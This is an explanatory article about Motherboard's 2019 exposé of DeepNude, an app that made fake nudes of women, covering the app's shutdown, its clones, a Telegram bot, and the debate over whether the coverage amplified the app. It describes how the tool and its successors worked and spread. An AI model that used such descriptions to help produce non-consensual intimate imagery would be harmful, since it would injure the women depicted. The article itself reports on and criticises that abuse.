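# Motherboard's 2019 exposé of the DeepNude app and the app's withdrawal

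## What was DeepNude, and what did Motherboard report about it?

DeepNude was a computer program that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. An anonymous programmer put it on sale for $50 in June 2019 and withdrew it days later, after Motherboard, the technology section of the media company Vice, reported on it. It was an early nudify app, meaning an app, website or chat bot that makes fake nude or sexual images from pictures of clothed people. The pictures it made were deepfakes, which are images, videos or recordings of a person made or altered with machine learning to look or sound real. In most of the app's likely uses, they were also non-consensual intimate imagery, which means nude or sexual images, real or fake, made or shared without the consent of the person shown.

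Motherboard published *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman* (Cole, 2019) on 26 June 2019. Its reporter, Samantha Cole, had been following deepfakes for a year and a half, longer than almost any other journalist. She tried the program, questioned its creator by email and collected reactions from an activist, two lawyers and a computer scientist. She also argued that worry about deepfakes as political disinformation had drawn attention away from the harm they were already doing to women.

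### Motherboard and the first deepfakes

In late 2017 Cole came across a Reddit user called "deepfakes", who was posting pornographic videos in which he had replaced the performers' faces with those of famous women. *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We’re All F**ked* (Cole, 2017) introduced his work to a general readership on 11 December. In a later essay for Vice, Cole recalled asking him whether the hobby might one day hurt people. He said he didn't think so, reasoning that any technology can do harm and that there was nothing wrong with more ordinary people taking up machine learning. Within weeks other Reddit users had packaged the method as FakeApp, a program that automated much of the technical work, and according to Vice some of them moved on from celebrities to private people, including girls they had known at high school.

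Several companies acted soon after a reporter contacted them. The chat service Discord shut a deepfakes group in January 2018, reportedly after Business Insider contacted it, according to Sophos News (2018). Twitter suspended one account within hours of a question from Motherboard, according to Vice's *Twitter Is the Latest Platform to Ban AI-Generated Porn*. Pornhub told Motherboard in a statement that it would remove deepfakes as non-consensual content, which The Next Web's *Twitter, Pornhub and other platforms ban AI-generated celebrity porn* (2018) reprinted. Reddit left Motherboard's requests unanswered for 12 days, then on 7 February rewrote its rule on involuntary pornography and closed the r/deepfakes forum, which had nearly 90,000 subscribers, according to Vice's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018). Under the new rule, Reddit also closed older forums for fakes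 that people had made by hand in Photoshop. DW's *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn* (2018) quoted a Reddit user who attributed the change to "the attention on deepfakes and not their own morals". The timing fits that reading, though Reddit did not give that reason.

The bans had limited effect. On the day of Reddit's decision, Motherboard warned that deepfake makers had already moved to other channels and their own websites. In April, The Next Web's *Pornhub promised to ban ‘deepfakes’ videos. And it failed miserably* (2018) relayed a BuzzFeed finding that searching Pornhub for "deepfake" still returned more than 70 videos. By January 2019, the victims included women with no public profile. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fake-porn videos are being weaponized to harass and humiliate women* (2019) opened with a woman whose face someone had grafted onto a pornographic actress without her knowledge.

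### A consumer product

DeepNude was much easier to use than any of this. Its website went up on 23 June 2019 with sample results and downloads for Windows and Linux. The Next Web's *This repulsive app generates nudes from photos of clothed women* (2019) gave March as the launch date, but the June date is better supported because the security company Deeptrace, which consulted DeepNude's site on 27 June, also reported it. The program ran offline on the user's computer. Cole found that it installed like any other Windows application and required no technical skill.

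In the free version, a large watermark covered part of each picture. A $50 version replaced it with a stamp reading "FAKE" in the upper left corner, which Cole pointed out anyone could crop or paint out. DeepNude's website, in a passage quoted by Dazed, said the watermarks in both versions covered the face, which does not match Cole's description. A mark across the face would have done much more than a corner stamp to stop people from passing the pictures off as real.

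The creator, who asked Cole to call him Alberto, told her that he had started from pix2pix, open-source software by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* (Isola, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) introduced it as a general tool for turning one kind of picture into another, such as a street map into an aerial photograph, a black-and-white picture into a colour one, or a daytime scene into the same scene at night. The older way to train a network to do this was to penalise each pixel that differed from the correct picture. Many different outputs are usually plausible, and a network trained that way keeps the penalty low by averaging them, which produces a blurry picture.

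Pix2pix avoids this problem by using a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator makes images, and the discriminator classifies images as real or generated. The two are trained alternately, so the discriminator gets better at detecting generated images while the generator learns to make images that the discriminator misclassifies. Blurred images are easy to detect, so the generator learns to avoid them. In pix2pix the discriminator also receives the original picture and classifies whether the two images belong together. When Isola and colleagues left this step out, the generator made nearly the same image whatever photograph it was given. They also kept a version of the old pixel-by-pixel penalty as a second term, which holds the output close to the correct answer.

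A network of this kind fills the clothed area with what its training pictures make likely, given the pose, the light and the surrounding skin, so the result doesn't reveal the person's actual body. Alberto said he had used more than 10,000 photographs of nude women, and none of men, because pictures of nude women were easier to find online. The software could therefore produce only female anatomy, whoever was in the photograph. This limit came from the data, not the technique, and Alberto told Cole he hoped to make a male version.

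### What the test showed

Motherboard tested the program on a Windows computer with photos of women and men of various skin tones, in anything from full clothing to string bikinis. Cole gave the number once as "dozens of photos" and once as more than a dozen. The results varied widely. The convincing ones came from well-lit, high-resolution photos of women in swimwear facing the camera, especially those from *Sports Illustrated* swimsuit issues. With those photos, the program added plausible shadows and anatomical detail, and Cole called the result passably realistic.

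Most other pictures, especially low-resolution ones, came out with visible flaws. Odd angles, unusual lighting and some kinds of clothing made the program fail completely. It replaced a man's trousers with a vulva and ruined an image of the cartoon character Jessica Rabbit. The Next Web tried the free version on a few of its own pictures a day later and got similar results. The app worked to some degree but failed on full-length dresses. The Register's *DeepNude's makers tried to deep-six their pervy AI app* (2019) suggested that the software worked best on posed, professional-looking photographs because much of its training material was probably in that style.

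Motherboard's test was informal. Cole gave no success rate, and the reporters judged the realism themselves. Isola and colleagues, by comparison, had shown about 50 people per algorithm a series of real and generated images for one second each and asked them to pick the fake. Motherboard's test still showed that a person without skills could get a believable fake from the right kind of photograph, and such photographs were common because many people post holiday pictures in swimwear.

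DeepNude required much less effort than earlier methods. Alberto said processing took 30 seconds on a normal computer. According to Cole, a believable face-swap video took hours or days to make, and in late 2017 it had also required hundreds of pictures of the victim. In 2019, one commercial service that Deeptrace examined still required 250 photographs and two days. Cole estimated that a skilled Photoshop user would need several minutes to turn a clothed portrait into a realistic nude, but learning to do so takes time.

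### The creator's defence and the replies

Alberto traced the idea to advertisements for X-ray glasses in the 1960s and 70s magazines he read as a child. When he learned that a GAN could turn a daytime photograph into a night scene, he realized it might also turn a picture of a dressed person into a nude. He described himself as a technology enthusiast, not a voyeur, and said he had worked on the program for fun until failed start-ups and money trouble led him to sell it. He told Cole, unprompted, that he had asked himself whether it was right and whether it could hurt someone.

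His answer rested on two claims. The first was that someone could do the same with Photoshop after a few hours of tutorials, so DeepNude changed little for a person with bad intentions. This is roughly true of a determined abuser but much less so of everybody else. A few hours of practice is enough to deter someone acting on a whim, such as a teenager with a classmate's photograph, and DeepNude removed that obstacle.

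His second claim, which was stronger, was that the technology was available to everyone: "If I don’t do it, someone else will do it in a year." The Berkeley group had published its code, and Isola and colleagues noted that many internet users, a lot of them artists, had already adapted it to their own projects with little trouble. But even if Alberto was right about the year, his argument was only about timing and did not justify releasing the tool himself or charging for it. He added that DeepNude only created images and did not send them anywhere, which left users responsible for what followed.

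None of the four people Cole quoted answered this reasoning point by point, but some of their comments bear on it. Katelyn Bowden, who ran Badass, an organisation that campaigns against revenge porn, said that a person could now become a victim without ever having taken a nude photograph. She wanted the technology kept from the public. Danielle Citron, then a law professor at the University of Maryland, called the app an "invasion of sexual privacy". She accepted that the body in the picture is not the victim's own, but said that other people believe they are seeing her naked. One deepfake victim had told Citron that she felt her body no longer belonged to her. On this view, the picture can injure someone even if it is inaccurate, and before anyone has shown it to be false.

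Hany Farid, a Berkeley computer scientist who specialises in detecting manipulated images, was shocked at how easy the program was to use. He said that detection had to improve, social media companies needed clearer rules and legislators had to think about regulation. He also wanted researchers to consider how others might misuse their work before they released it, a concern that applied to pix2pix, which was developed at Berkeley.

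The attorney Carrie Goldberg, whose firm represents victims of revenge porn, explained why the law offered little help. By January 2019, 41 US states had laws against revenge porn, according to Fortune (2019). Most of them did not cover deepfakes, Goldberg told Cole, because the nudity in the picture is not the victim's own, and federal law protected the platforms on which the pictures spread. Fortune mentioned that lawmakers could extend the state laws to fakes. In the meantime, a victim could sue for defamation, for being shown in a "false light", or under the right of publicity, which concerns the use of a person's likeness. But the victim would have to identify a defendant, and a "FAKE" stamp might have complicated a claim that the picture deceived anyone. Cole also expected little from the DEEPFAKES Accountability Act, a bill introduced in Congress that same month. Goldberg advised the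 public not to click, link, share or like.

### Had disinformation hidden the main harm?

Cole's larger argument repeated one from her 2018 essay, where she complained that news coverage had skipped over sex and consent to focus on the prospect of a faked president launching missiles. She thought DeepNude removed any doubt about what the technology was for, because the app could only make fake nudes.

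The best figures of the time support her account of how people were using deepfakes. In *The State of Deepfakes*, Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019) counted deepfake videos online in June and July 2019 for Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold detection technology. They found 14,678, up from 7,964 in December 2018, and 96% were pornographic. The four largest deepfake pornography sites had drawn more than 134 million views. Everyone Deeptrace identified in the pornographic videos it analysed was a woman, while 61% of those in the YouTube deepfakes it examined were men. The report also covered two political crises, in Gabon and Malaysia, in which people had denounced a video as a deepfake. Experts found no signs of manipulation in either video.

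These numbers have their own bias. Deeptrace searched the English-language web, largely by keyword, and identified victims by looking up their names in Wikidata, a public database that covers notable people. This method was very unlikely to identify private women, so the finding that 99% of the victims worked in entertainment probably reflects the search more than the victims. The count also excluded still images, the only thing DeepNude made, so if anything the figures understate the kind of abuse Cole was writing about. They don't show which harm was worse, since a single well-timed political fake might do disproportionate damage.

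The evidence on press coverage is more mixed. Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson (2021), in *Conjecturing fearful futures*, read 387 English-language news stories on deepfakes from January 2018 to 1 July 2019, five days after Cole's article. They found journalists preoccupied with future fake news, often describing detailed but fictional worst cases, and seldom with incidents that had already happened. This is close to Cole's complaint. Gosse and Burkell, however, identified four problems that news media associated with deepfakes: non-consensual sexual content, false beliefs, damage to politics, and the ease of making and spreading the videos. Cole's work and reports such as the Inquirer's had documented the sexual abuse of women, but it had received less attention than its share of actual deepfakes warranted.

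## Why did the creator withdraw the app, and what happened to the copies?

Alberto ended DeepNude about a day after Cole's article appeared, and only hours after promising to bring it back. The article went up on the afternoon of Wednesday 26 June 2019, and the resulting traffic crashed DeepNude's server. On Thursday the project tweeted that its small team had not expected so many visitors and needed to fix some bugs, and that the app would be back "in a few days". Dazed reproduced the tweet. It was posted at about 11:11 UTC, based on the time encoded in its ID number, which appears in the link given by Naked Security's *$50 DeepNude app undresses women with a single click* (2019). That was early morning in New York and early afternoon in Estonia, which the creators listed as their location.

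By then other outlets had picked up the story, and criticism was growing on social media. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against non-consensual intimate imagery, tweeted that the app was "a horrifically destructive invention" and that it hoped its makers would soon "suffer consequences", according to AFP's *'DeepNude' app to 'undress' women shut down after furor* (2019). AFP did not give the hour of the tweet, so it may have come after the closure. Alberto was still answering reporters on Thursday, when he repeated to The Verge that someone else would soon have made such an app, but added that his team "will quit it for sure" if they saw people misusing it, according to Kastrenakes's *Controversial deepfake app DeepNude shuts down hours after being exposed*, published later that day.

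The statement ending the app came at about 18:12 UTC (2:12 p.m. in New York), judging by the ID of the tweet that The Daily Dot embedded. That was about seven hours after the promise to return. The Daily Dot placed the statement "early Thursday", but Cole (2019), in *Creator of DeepNude, App That Undresses Photos of Women, Takes It Offline*, put it in the afternoon, which matches the tweet ID.

In the statement, the team said it had made DeepNude for users' entertainment, expecting a few sales a month "in a controlled manner", and had never thought the app would go viral. It said that if 500,000 people used the app, "the probability that people will misuse it is too high", even with watermarks. The team would release no more versions, and nobody had permission to keep using the program. Buyers would get refunds, according to BBC News' *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut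 down*. The team also called the app "not that great", said it suited only particular photos, and concluded that the world was "not yet ready for DeepNude".

### Conflicting dates

The evidence that the app closed on 27 June is much better than the evidence for the later date some accounts give. Synced's *DeepFake Nudie App Goes Viral, Then Shuts Down* (2019) put the closure two days after Motherboard's story, and Ajder, Patrini and Cavalli's *Automating Image Abuse* (2020), written for Sensity, gave 28 June. Sensity was previously called Deeptrace, and its 2019 report under that name said the site went down within 24 hours of Cole's article but misdated the article to 27 June. Time zones don't explain the later date, since it was still the evening of Thursday 27 June in Amsterdam, where the company is based, when the statement appeared. The site had already been down for much of that day,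 as Business Insider's *The world is not yet ready for DeepNude* (2019) noted, so the statement made an existing outage permanent.

The launch date is less certain. DeepNude's website went up on 23 June, but the statement said the project was months old, and a team that had been selling for four days could hardly have formed expectations about monthly sales. Synced and The Next Web both dated the launch to March. Mic's *An app that makes deepfake nudes was shut down by its creator* says DeepNude "first cropped up online a few months ago" but had no publicly available app until 23 June. If that is right, the March date refers to an earlier and much quieter stage of the project.

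### Possible motives

The crash took DeepNude offline, but it doesn't explain why the app stayed offline. On Thursday morning the team treated the overload as a technical problem they could fix in a few days. Alberto had told Cole that he was short of money, and every visitor was a possible $50 sale, so the overload alone gave him a reason to pay for more servers.

The reason given in the statement was fear of misuse, which makes some sense. A risk that seems small with a few buyers a month seems larger with half a million users, which is close to the number of visits the site received that June. The reason also fits what Alberto had told The Verge a few hours earlier, although he spoke then of seeing misuse and the statement mentioned only its probability. But he had already considered the possible harm before Wednesday's article and kept selling the program, and all that had changed since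 then was how many people knew about it.

Mary Anne Franks, a law professor and the president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, was glad that the app was gone but said that the reasoning "makes no sense". In her view, the app's intended use was itself the harm, so there was no proper use to distinguish from misuse. This is a strong ethical objection to the statement but weaker evidence of what Alberto believed, because he may have sincerely distinguished between making a picture in private and using it to harass someone.

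Most news reports favoured public condemnation as the explanation. Cole wrote that the creator was killing the software after a "viral backlash", and AFP credited a social media uproar. The timing supports this explanation, since criticism was building in the hours between the two tweets, but the creator's statement did not mention the critics. This motive is also hard to separate from the previous one, because the critics were telling him that people would use his program to hurt women. He may have given up because they convinced him, because he wanted the attention to stop, or both.

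He may also have feared for himself. He had asked Cole to use an alias, and reporters from several countries were now writing about him while strangers called for his punishment. The legal danger was limited because revenge porn laws covered fakes poorly in 2019, but being named could have ended his career in software. No direct evidence supports this motive, though he would have had little reason to announce it while hiding his identity.

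The statement's line "We don't want to make money this way" is harder to take at face value given the reported sale of the app three weeks later. According to Ajder and colleagues' 2019 report, the original creators listed DeepNude on an online marketplace for businesses on 19 July for $30,000, and an anonymous buyer bought it. The 2020 report describes the deal as a sale of the DeepNude licence for $30,000, and dates the sale itself, not the listing, to 19 July. Both accounts come from one company, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

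If the sale took place as described, Alberto was willing after all to make money from the software, and to hand it to someone who might well put it back on the market. "This way" could have meant only selling copies to the public. He may also have changed his mind once free copies were everywhere and withholding the program no longer protected anyone. Still, someone mainly worried about misuse would have had good reason to delete the code, and selling it fits better with wanting to escape the publicity.

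The creator's motive cannot be proved, because the evidence is what he said anonymously to reporters and on Twitter, and he had an obvious interest in looking responsible. The order of events makes it fairly clear that the crash alone did not end DeepNude, since he had already decided to repair it.

### Why withdrawal could not recall the software

Withdrawing DeepNude could not immediately stop everyone from using it, because the program processed pictures on the user's computer, not on its creator's servers. Its essential part was the trained model, the large set of numbers that the neural networks had learned from photographs of nude women. According to The Register, the program downloaded this model once, after installation, as three files totalling 2.1GB from rented Amazon storage. After that, it could run without anything more from its creator.

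Alberto shut down the storage, so the installer would not work on its own, but people who already had the model included it when they passed the program on. He had scrambled the files slightly, probably to keep other software from using them, but programmers still took the application apart. His remaining safeguard was a sentence in the statement saying that sharing the software would violate the website's terms, though the same statement predicted that "surely some copies" would circulate.

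### The clones of summer 2019

Within days, other people were offering many copies, modified versions and reimplementations of the app. By 2 July, a reader had told The Register that hundreds of people were sharing copies of the $50 version, cracked to run without a licence. Some of these contained malware. Others worked better than the original, because programmers had already fixed bugs in a program known for crashing and removed the automatic watermarks, which Alberto had named as his safety measure.

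The Verge's *Copies of AI deepfake app DeepNude are easily accessible online*, published on 3 July, confirmed that several copies were in circulation, including one that left no watermark. Many people sharing the software said its pictures disappointed them. The Verge also described a person who posted an open-source version, complained that others wanted to "censor knowledge", and mocked the idea that the app could harm women.

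Alberto no longer had any control over these copies, so any further restraint had to come from the companies that the clones depended on to reach users. Discord, a chat service that had closed a deepfakes group the year before, was the first to act. On Monday 1 July it banned a server, its term for a group chat, whose organisers asked for $20 "donations" in return for a supposedly improved DeepNude. Motherboard's *Discord Just Banned a Server Selling DeepNude* quoted a spokesperson who said that non-consensual pornography "warrants an instant shut down" whenever the company identifies it. The organisers said on Twitter that they would start a website instead. The Register found the same sales announcement on a second Discord server with thousands of members, and another server promoting DeepNude had more than 20,000.

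GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers share code, then removed several repositories, or project folders, derived from DeepNude, Motherboard reported on 9 July. A spokesperson said that GitHub does not proactively monitor what users post but investigates reports of abuse. The company relied on its ban on "sexually obscene" content, while Discord had cited the lack of consent. GitHub's rule fit the case poorly, because it expressly allowed some code related to sexuality, and the passage Motherboard quoted did not mention the people in the pictures. A repository can also hold code that generates pornography without containing any itself.

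One of the removed repositories may have been Alberto's own. Harin (2019), in *GitHub Bans Copies Of DeepNude, The App Used To Undresses Women*, wrote that the team behind the app had uploaded its core algorithm and that GitHub removed it along with the rest. If so, Alberto had begun giving the software away within two weeks of saying that nobody was allowed to use it. Other reports don't confirm this. Motherboard quoted one repository's description, "only the core algorithm, not the user interface", and this is probably the repository Harin meant, but Motherboard did not attribute it to Alberto. It identified another as a reimplementation built by reverse-engineering the app. Thalen (2019), in *GitHub bans copies of ‘DeepNude’ app that undresses women in photos*, attributed the code to people who had downloaded the program and made their own versions.

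Open-source copies had reappeared on GitHub by mid-July, according to *The Scariest Thing About DeepNude Wasn't the Software* (Alptraum, 2019). Deeptrace also found two new websites that offered an allegedly improved DeepNude as a service, at prices from $1 a photo to $20 for a month of unlimited use. These sites sold pictures instead of software, so customers didn't have to install anything.

### The Telegram bot

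The best-documented successor was a bot, or automated account, that someone launched on the messaging app Telegram on 11 July 2019, two weeks after the withdrawal. It replied to a photograph of a clothed woman with a fake nude and, like the original, worked only on pictures of women. Ajder, Patrini and Cavalli, who investigated it for Sensity in 2020, judged that it probably ran on an open-source version of DeepNude, but they did not say that they had seen its code.

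The bot's operators processed images on their own servers, so users needed only a phone rather than the Windows or Linux computer, ideally with a powerful graphics processor, that DeepNude had required. The bot was free, but users could pay about $1.50 for a pack of credits that removed watermarks and let them skip the queue.

The researchers examined the bot and seven related Telegram channels where users got technical help, chatted and posted results. They recorded membership, counted the pictures in the two busiest image-sharing channels, looked at where the original photographs seemed to come from, and reviewed the results of user polls in the main channel. At the end of July 2020, the seven channels had 103,585 members in total, including an unknown number of people who had joined several. The report's summary gives 101,080 without explaining the difference. The main channel had 45,615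 members. It grew fastest at the start, from 9,088 to 36,689 over the report's first six counts, then added only about 9,000 over the next six.

By the end of July 2020, users had publicly posted 104,852 fake nudes in the two channels. The report's summary gives this as approximately 104,852 women, and many news stories repeated it, but the researchers had counted pictures. The number of victims could be lower, since one woman may appear in several pictures, or higher, since the count excludes pictures that users kept or sent privately. The researchers thought the true total was probably much higher. BuzzFeed News' *Thousands Of Women Have No Idea* attributed to them a figure of more than 680,000 women whose photos users had uploaded to the bot. That figure is not in the report, so it is difficult to check.

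According to the summary, the number of public images rose by 198% in three months, but this figure needs some care because the report gives monthly counts for only one of the two channels. That channel held less than a quarter of the images, and its monthly count rose by about 62% from April to July, so most of the increase must have come from the other channel.

In one of the polls, 63% of respondents said they wanted to undress women they knew in real life, according to Rappler (2020), which wrongly described the poll as Sensity's own. Ajder and colleagues reported that 70% chose private individuals of all kinds and 16% chose celebrities. The poll had been open since 23 July 2019. Its respondents were self-selected, and what they said they wanted may differ from what they did. However, the pictures also suggested that most targets were private individuals, since most of the originals seemed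 to come from social media pages or private messages. A limited number showed girls who appeared to be underage. By contrast, nearly all the victims Deeptrace could identify in its 2019 study of videos were entertainers.

A separate poll of more than 7,200 users suggested that 70% lived in Russia or other former Soviet countries, and the bot's promoters advertised it on VK, Russia's largest social network. The women in the pictures came from a wider area, including Argentina, Italy and the United States. The researchers identified only a handful of them, and none replied when contacted, Patrini told MIT Technology Review. The study therefore counts the pictures people made and posted, but includes no first-hand accounts of what happened to the women pictured.

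Sensity passed its findings to Telegram, VK and the police, and withheld the bot's name when it published. Telegram and VK had not replied by then, and Patrini said he had seen no "tangible effect on these communities". Italy's data protection authority opened an investigation into Telegram after the disclosure, according to an update to the online summary of Sensity's *Automating Image Abuse*.

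## Did the coverage spread the app as well as stop it?

Motherboard's article almost certainly brought DeepNude many new users in the day before the app closed. This effect, where reporting on a harmful thing brings it more attention and use, is called amplification. Its size is much harder to establish, because the only traffic figures come from the app's creator and nobody knows how the app would have grown without the coverage.

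### The traffic figures

In their 2019 report for Deeptrace, Ajder and colleagues cited the creator's June figures of 545,162 visits to the website and 95,464 active users. The site had opened on 23 June, so these totals cover about a week. The researchers thought most of the activity "likely" fell within 24 hours of Cole's article, but they gave no daily figures to support this.

A visit is one arrival at a website, so someone who comes back three times adds three more visits. Many people probably did come back, because the server was failing. Deeptrace didn't define "active users". Web analytics services often use the term for the number of separate people who visit a site, which would mean each person came nearly six times on average. If it meant people who ran the program, there was about one user for every six visits. But the program worked offline, so the creator may have had no way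 to count the people who ran it.

Later accounts changed these figures. In the 2020 report, Ajder and colleagues wrote of over 500,000 "visitors" and 95,000 "downloads", without explaining why they no longer called these visits and active users. *Seeing Through Poor Uses of AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, stated without a source that people had downloaded the app more than 500,000 times, over five times Sensity's figure for downloads. The number may have come from the creator's closing statement, which AFP quoted, but he had only written about what would happen "if 500,000 people use it".

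Even a download didn't guarantee a working copy, because the program still had to fetch its model after installation. IANS's *Deepfake app DeepNude shuts down after going viral* reported that people had trouble downloading the app during the rush. Some visitors must also have been journalists, critics or curious people. Nobody counted the pictures users made, so none of these figures measures harm.

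### How much did the article cause?

The timing is the best evidence that press coverage caused the surge. BBC News attributed the server crash to people trying to download the software after Motherboard's story, and IANS wrote that the app's popularity "skyrocketed" on 26 June. The only hint of earlier demand is the creator's remark that he had expected a few sales a month, quoted in The Independent's *App which used algorithm to 'undress' women and create fake nudes*. The remark describes his expectations rather than recorded sales, and he had reason to make the project look small.

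Other outlets besides Motherboard contributed to the surge. AFP also named The Washington Post among those that had shown what the app could do, and some later coverage read like a product listing. The Next Web called the app repulsive in its headline, but told readers that it was free to try, what the full version cost and how much disk space it needed.

A researcher would need daily user counts from before and after 26 June to estimate how many users the coverage added, and ideally the same counts for a similar app that no one had written about. Neither set of counts is public. DeepNude had also been openly on sale for only three days when the article appeared, which is too short a period to show a trend.

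The Telegram bot of July 2019 suggests that such tools could grow without the press. According to a poll of its users, VK and promotion on other Telegram channels played a significant part in attracting them. But the bot was probably built on DeepNude, so the coverage may have helped it indirectly by bringing the app to the attention of people who could build such a bot.

The name has also lasted. Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, searched for "deepnude" on Google, Yahoo and Bing, and each returned at least one working tool in the first 20 results, according to 404 Media's *New Research Shows Deepfake Harassment Tools Spread on Social Media*. For *Dangerous by Design*, the Tech Transparency Project searched Apple's and Google's app stores for the same word and found several working apps. Search supplied 25% of the traffic to the ten most visited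 nudify sites, although direct visits supplied 52.4%, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026). News reports helped make the name widely known, but so did the makers of clones, who had good reason to keep using it.

Publicity can spread nudify tools even when it comes from a victim. 404 Media reported that researchers had found a jump in mentions of these tools on Tumblr in early 2023, after a woman wrote there about being a target. Their data start in June 2020, too late to cover DeepNude, and mentions don't show how many people used the tools.

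### The celebrity pictures

Cole's article originally included five pairs of celebrity pictures, each showing the ordinary photograph beside DeepNude's version. Motherboard had covered the explicit parts. The editors took the pictures down early in the afternoon of 27 June, about an hour before Alberto withdrew the app. In a note under the article, they said they had realised the pictures could harm the women in them after hearing from readers, academic experts and colleagues, and that they "regret the error".

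There was a reasonable case for showing the results. The article's main claim was that an untrained person could now make a believable fake, and readers might want to judge for themselves whether the images were "passably realistic". An independent test was worth more than the samples on DeepNude's own site, which were advertising. The editors still held, in the same note, that it was important to show the consequences of new technology. Richard Tofel, president of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, made a similar argument about a degrading fake of a congresswoman that his organisation published days later. He said readers sometimes need a "visceral understanding" that words can't give them.

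Tofel was answering Shannon Palus, who criticised both decisions in an essay for Slate, which The Wire reprinted as *Fake Nudes Could Become a Big Problem*. She thought Cole's written description was enough, since everyone knows what a doctored photograph is. She wrote that the pictures themselves victimised the women they showed. She wanted editors to apply as high a standard to publishing them as they do to publishing photographs of dead bodies.

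ProPublica's case also differed because its picture came from a private Facebook group of Border Patrol agents and was evidence of what they had been sharing. Motherboard made its own pictures by running the program on photographs of women. Covering the explicit parts reduced the harm, but the women had not agreed to have their photographs used this way.

In CJR's *After DeepNude, ideas for more conscientious coverage of synthetic media* (2019), Kendra Albert, a clinical instructor at Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic, considered it irresponsible to publish a picture that didn't carry its own context, because a search engine can show it without the caption or article that explains it. When the website ISPR Presence News reposted Cole's article on 2 July, its editor noted that the deleted pictures were still easy to find by searching for the app's name.

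Palus and the other critics had the better argument, mainly because Motherboard soon found an adequate substitute. The editors replaced the lead picture with a DeepNude screenshot of an unidentifiable woman's torso, partly clothed and partly naked, which showed the effect about as well as a celebrity's face had. The Verge used an example in which the woman's face was mostly covered. Palus couldn't tell whether that woman had consented either, a doubt that using a consenting volunteer would have removed.

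### The wider criticism

Kelly Ellis, a software engineer, was among the readers who suggested that Cole had taken an obscure, harmful app and made it go viral. Dan Bateyko and Muira McCammon discussed the complaint in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), a magazine about the press. They recommended "strategic silence", meaning holding a story back for a time and linking sparingly, but did not conclude that reporters should have ignored DeepNude.

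Albert compared the problem to reporting on data breaches, where a reporter may write that stolen credit card numbers have appeared on a forum but doesn't link to it. Albert wanted the same care with harmful software, especially on GitHub, where anyone can copy the code freely. Joseph Cox of Motherboard had done something similar, waiting until GitHub had removed copies of DeepNude before publishing his July story about them. CJR complained that other outlets were still telling readers about new ways to get the software.

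The comparison works well for links but less well for warnings. People whose card numbers have leaked can cancel their cards without seeing the forum. A woman who learned about DeepNude could do very little with the information, since her photographs were already online. Tardáguila (2019) reported for the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, that one Twitter user advised girls to stop posting pictures of themselves altogether. That would have put the burden on the victims.

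Bateyko and McCammon also drew on work about publishing risky research. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) wrote *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* for machine learning researchers, but their distinctions apply to news. They call software that people can use directly for harm a "product hazard", because it helps those with little skill or only a weak motive. An "attention hazard" alerts people to a harmful possibility they might not have considered. DeepNude was already a product hazard, and press coverage added an attention hazard. The combination was worse than either alone, because readers who learned about the app could use it the same afternoon.

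Ovadya and Whittlestone also see a risk in staying quiet, because public concern may be what persuades companies to build defences. Reducing one hazard can therefore make another worse. They describe coordinated disclosure, the practice in computer security of telling the people who can fix a flaw before telling the public. DeepNude had no flaw for its maker to fix, since it worked as he had designed it to. The nearest equivalent would have been to approach the companies that the app depended on to reach users, such as those that stored its files and handled its payments.

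Lux Alptraum objected to the coverage for another reason. She wrote that most of it dealt with the technical advance and missed the sexist culture that made people want such a program, and that this culture would be far harder to erase than code. Her account of the demand fits what followed, as the software changed hands and moved to new platforms, and people kept using it on women they knew. Her criticism is less fair to Cole, whom she quoted and who had described the app as a way of claiming ownership of women's bodies.

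### The case for publishing

The strongest reply to Ellis is that DeepNude was already public. CJR wrote that Cole had heard of a programmer "planning to sell" the tool, but her article shows that it had been on public sale since 23 June. Its maker had put up a website to find customers. If Motherboard had not reported on the app, it would have stayed on sale, the people in the photographs would not have known it existed, and lawmakers would have lacked a concrete example of what deepfakes were doing to private women.

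Journalists' questions had also led platforms to act in early 2018, and CJR wrote that Cole expected the same this time. Karen Hao of MIT Technology Review told CJR that the subject needed more public attention so that people in power would see the consequences of their decisions. Cole answered that reporters judge every day whether something is newsworthy or "simply too small to be covered".

The evidence supports part of this. Official sales ended within about a day of publication, and Alberto probably would not have stopped then without the publicity. The actions by Discord and GitHub are weaker evidence, because they were removing copies, some of which probably existed only because the app had become famous. The argument about warning is also stronger for institutions than for individuals, who could do little to protect themselves.

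Alberto's claim that someone else would soon have built such an app could also serve as a defence of the coverage, since it implies that not reporting on the app would only have delayed the problem. But Ovadya and Whittlestone argue that slowing the spread of a harmful tool can give others time to prepare, and lawmakers in 2019 still needed that time.

### Separate decisions for an editor

Publishing was defensible, but the article didn't have to include everything it did. Motherboard's editors could have waited a few days and first asked the app's hosts to cut it off. Cole's article doesn't mention any such request. Waiting would have left the app on sale for longer, and companies don't always respond promptly, as Reddit's silence in 2018 and Telegram's in 2020 show. A short deadline would have limited the delay.

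Leaving out the name would have done more to limit amplification than leaving out a link, because anyone who knew the name could search for it. Later researchers often do this. The 2026 study *It Takes a Forum* refers to a widely promoted nudify app only as "Application A", and MIT Technology Review withheld a site's name in 2021. Deeptrace left out the names of two face-swapping projects in 2019 but printed DeepNude's, which was already well known by then. When an app isn't named, however, outsiders can't easily check the story or press the right companies to act. In DeepNude's case, anonymity might also have spared Alberto the public anger that probably helped to end the app.

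Cole also chose to quote Alberto, the programmer. CJR warned that coverage built around a programmer can sound like an advertisement, and Alberto's story about X-ray glasses did make the project seem playful. His answers were also useful, because they revealed how he had trained the program and that he had considered the harm before selling it. CJR preferred stories that begin with the people affected, and pointed to a Singaporean report about a woman whose photographs had been put through DeepNude. Tardáguila identified her as Rose, 27, who had found a fake nude of herself on a sex forum. The Singaporean report came out in July. On 26 June, three days after the launch, Cole may not have been able to find anyone in Rose's position, and she turned to an activist and lawyers who worked with victims of similar abuse.

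## What has reporting achieved against similar apps since 2019?

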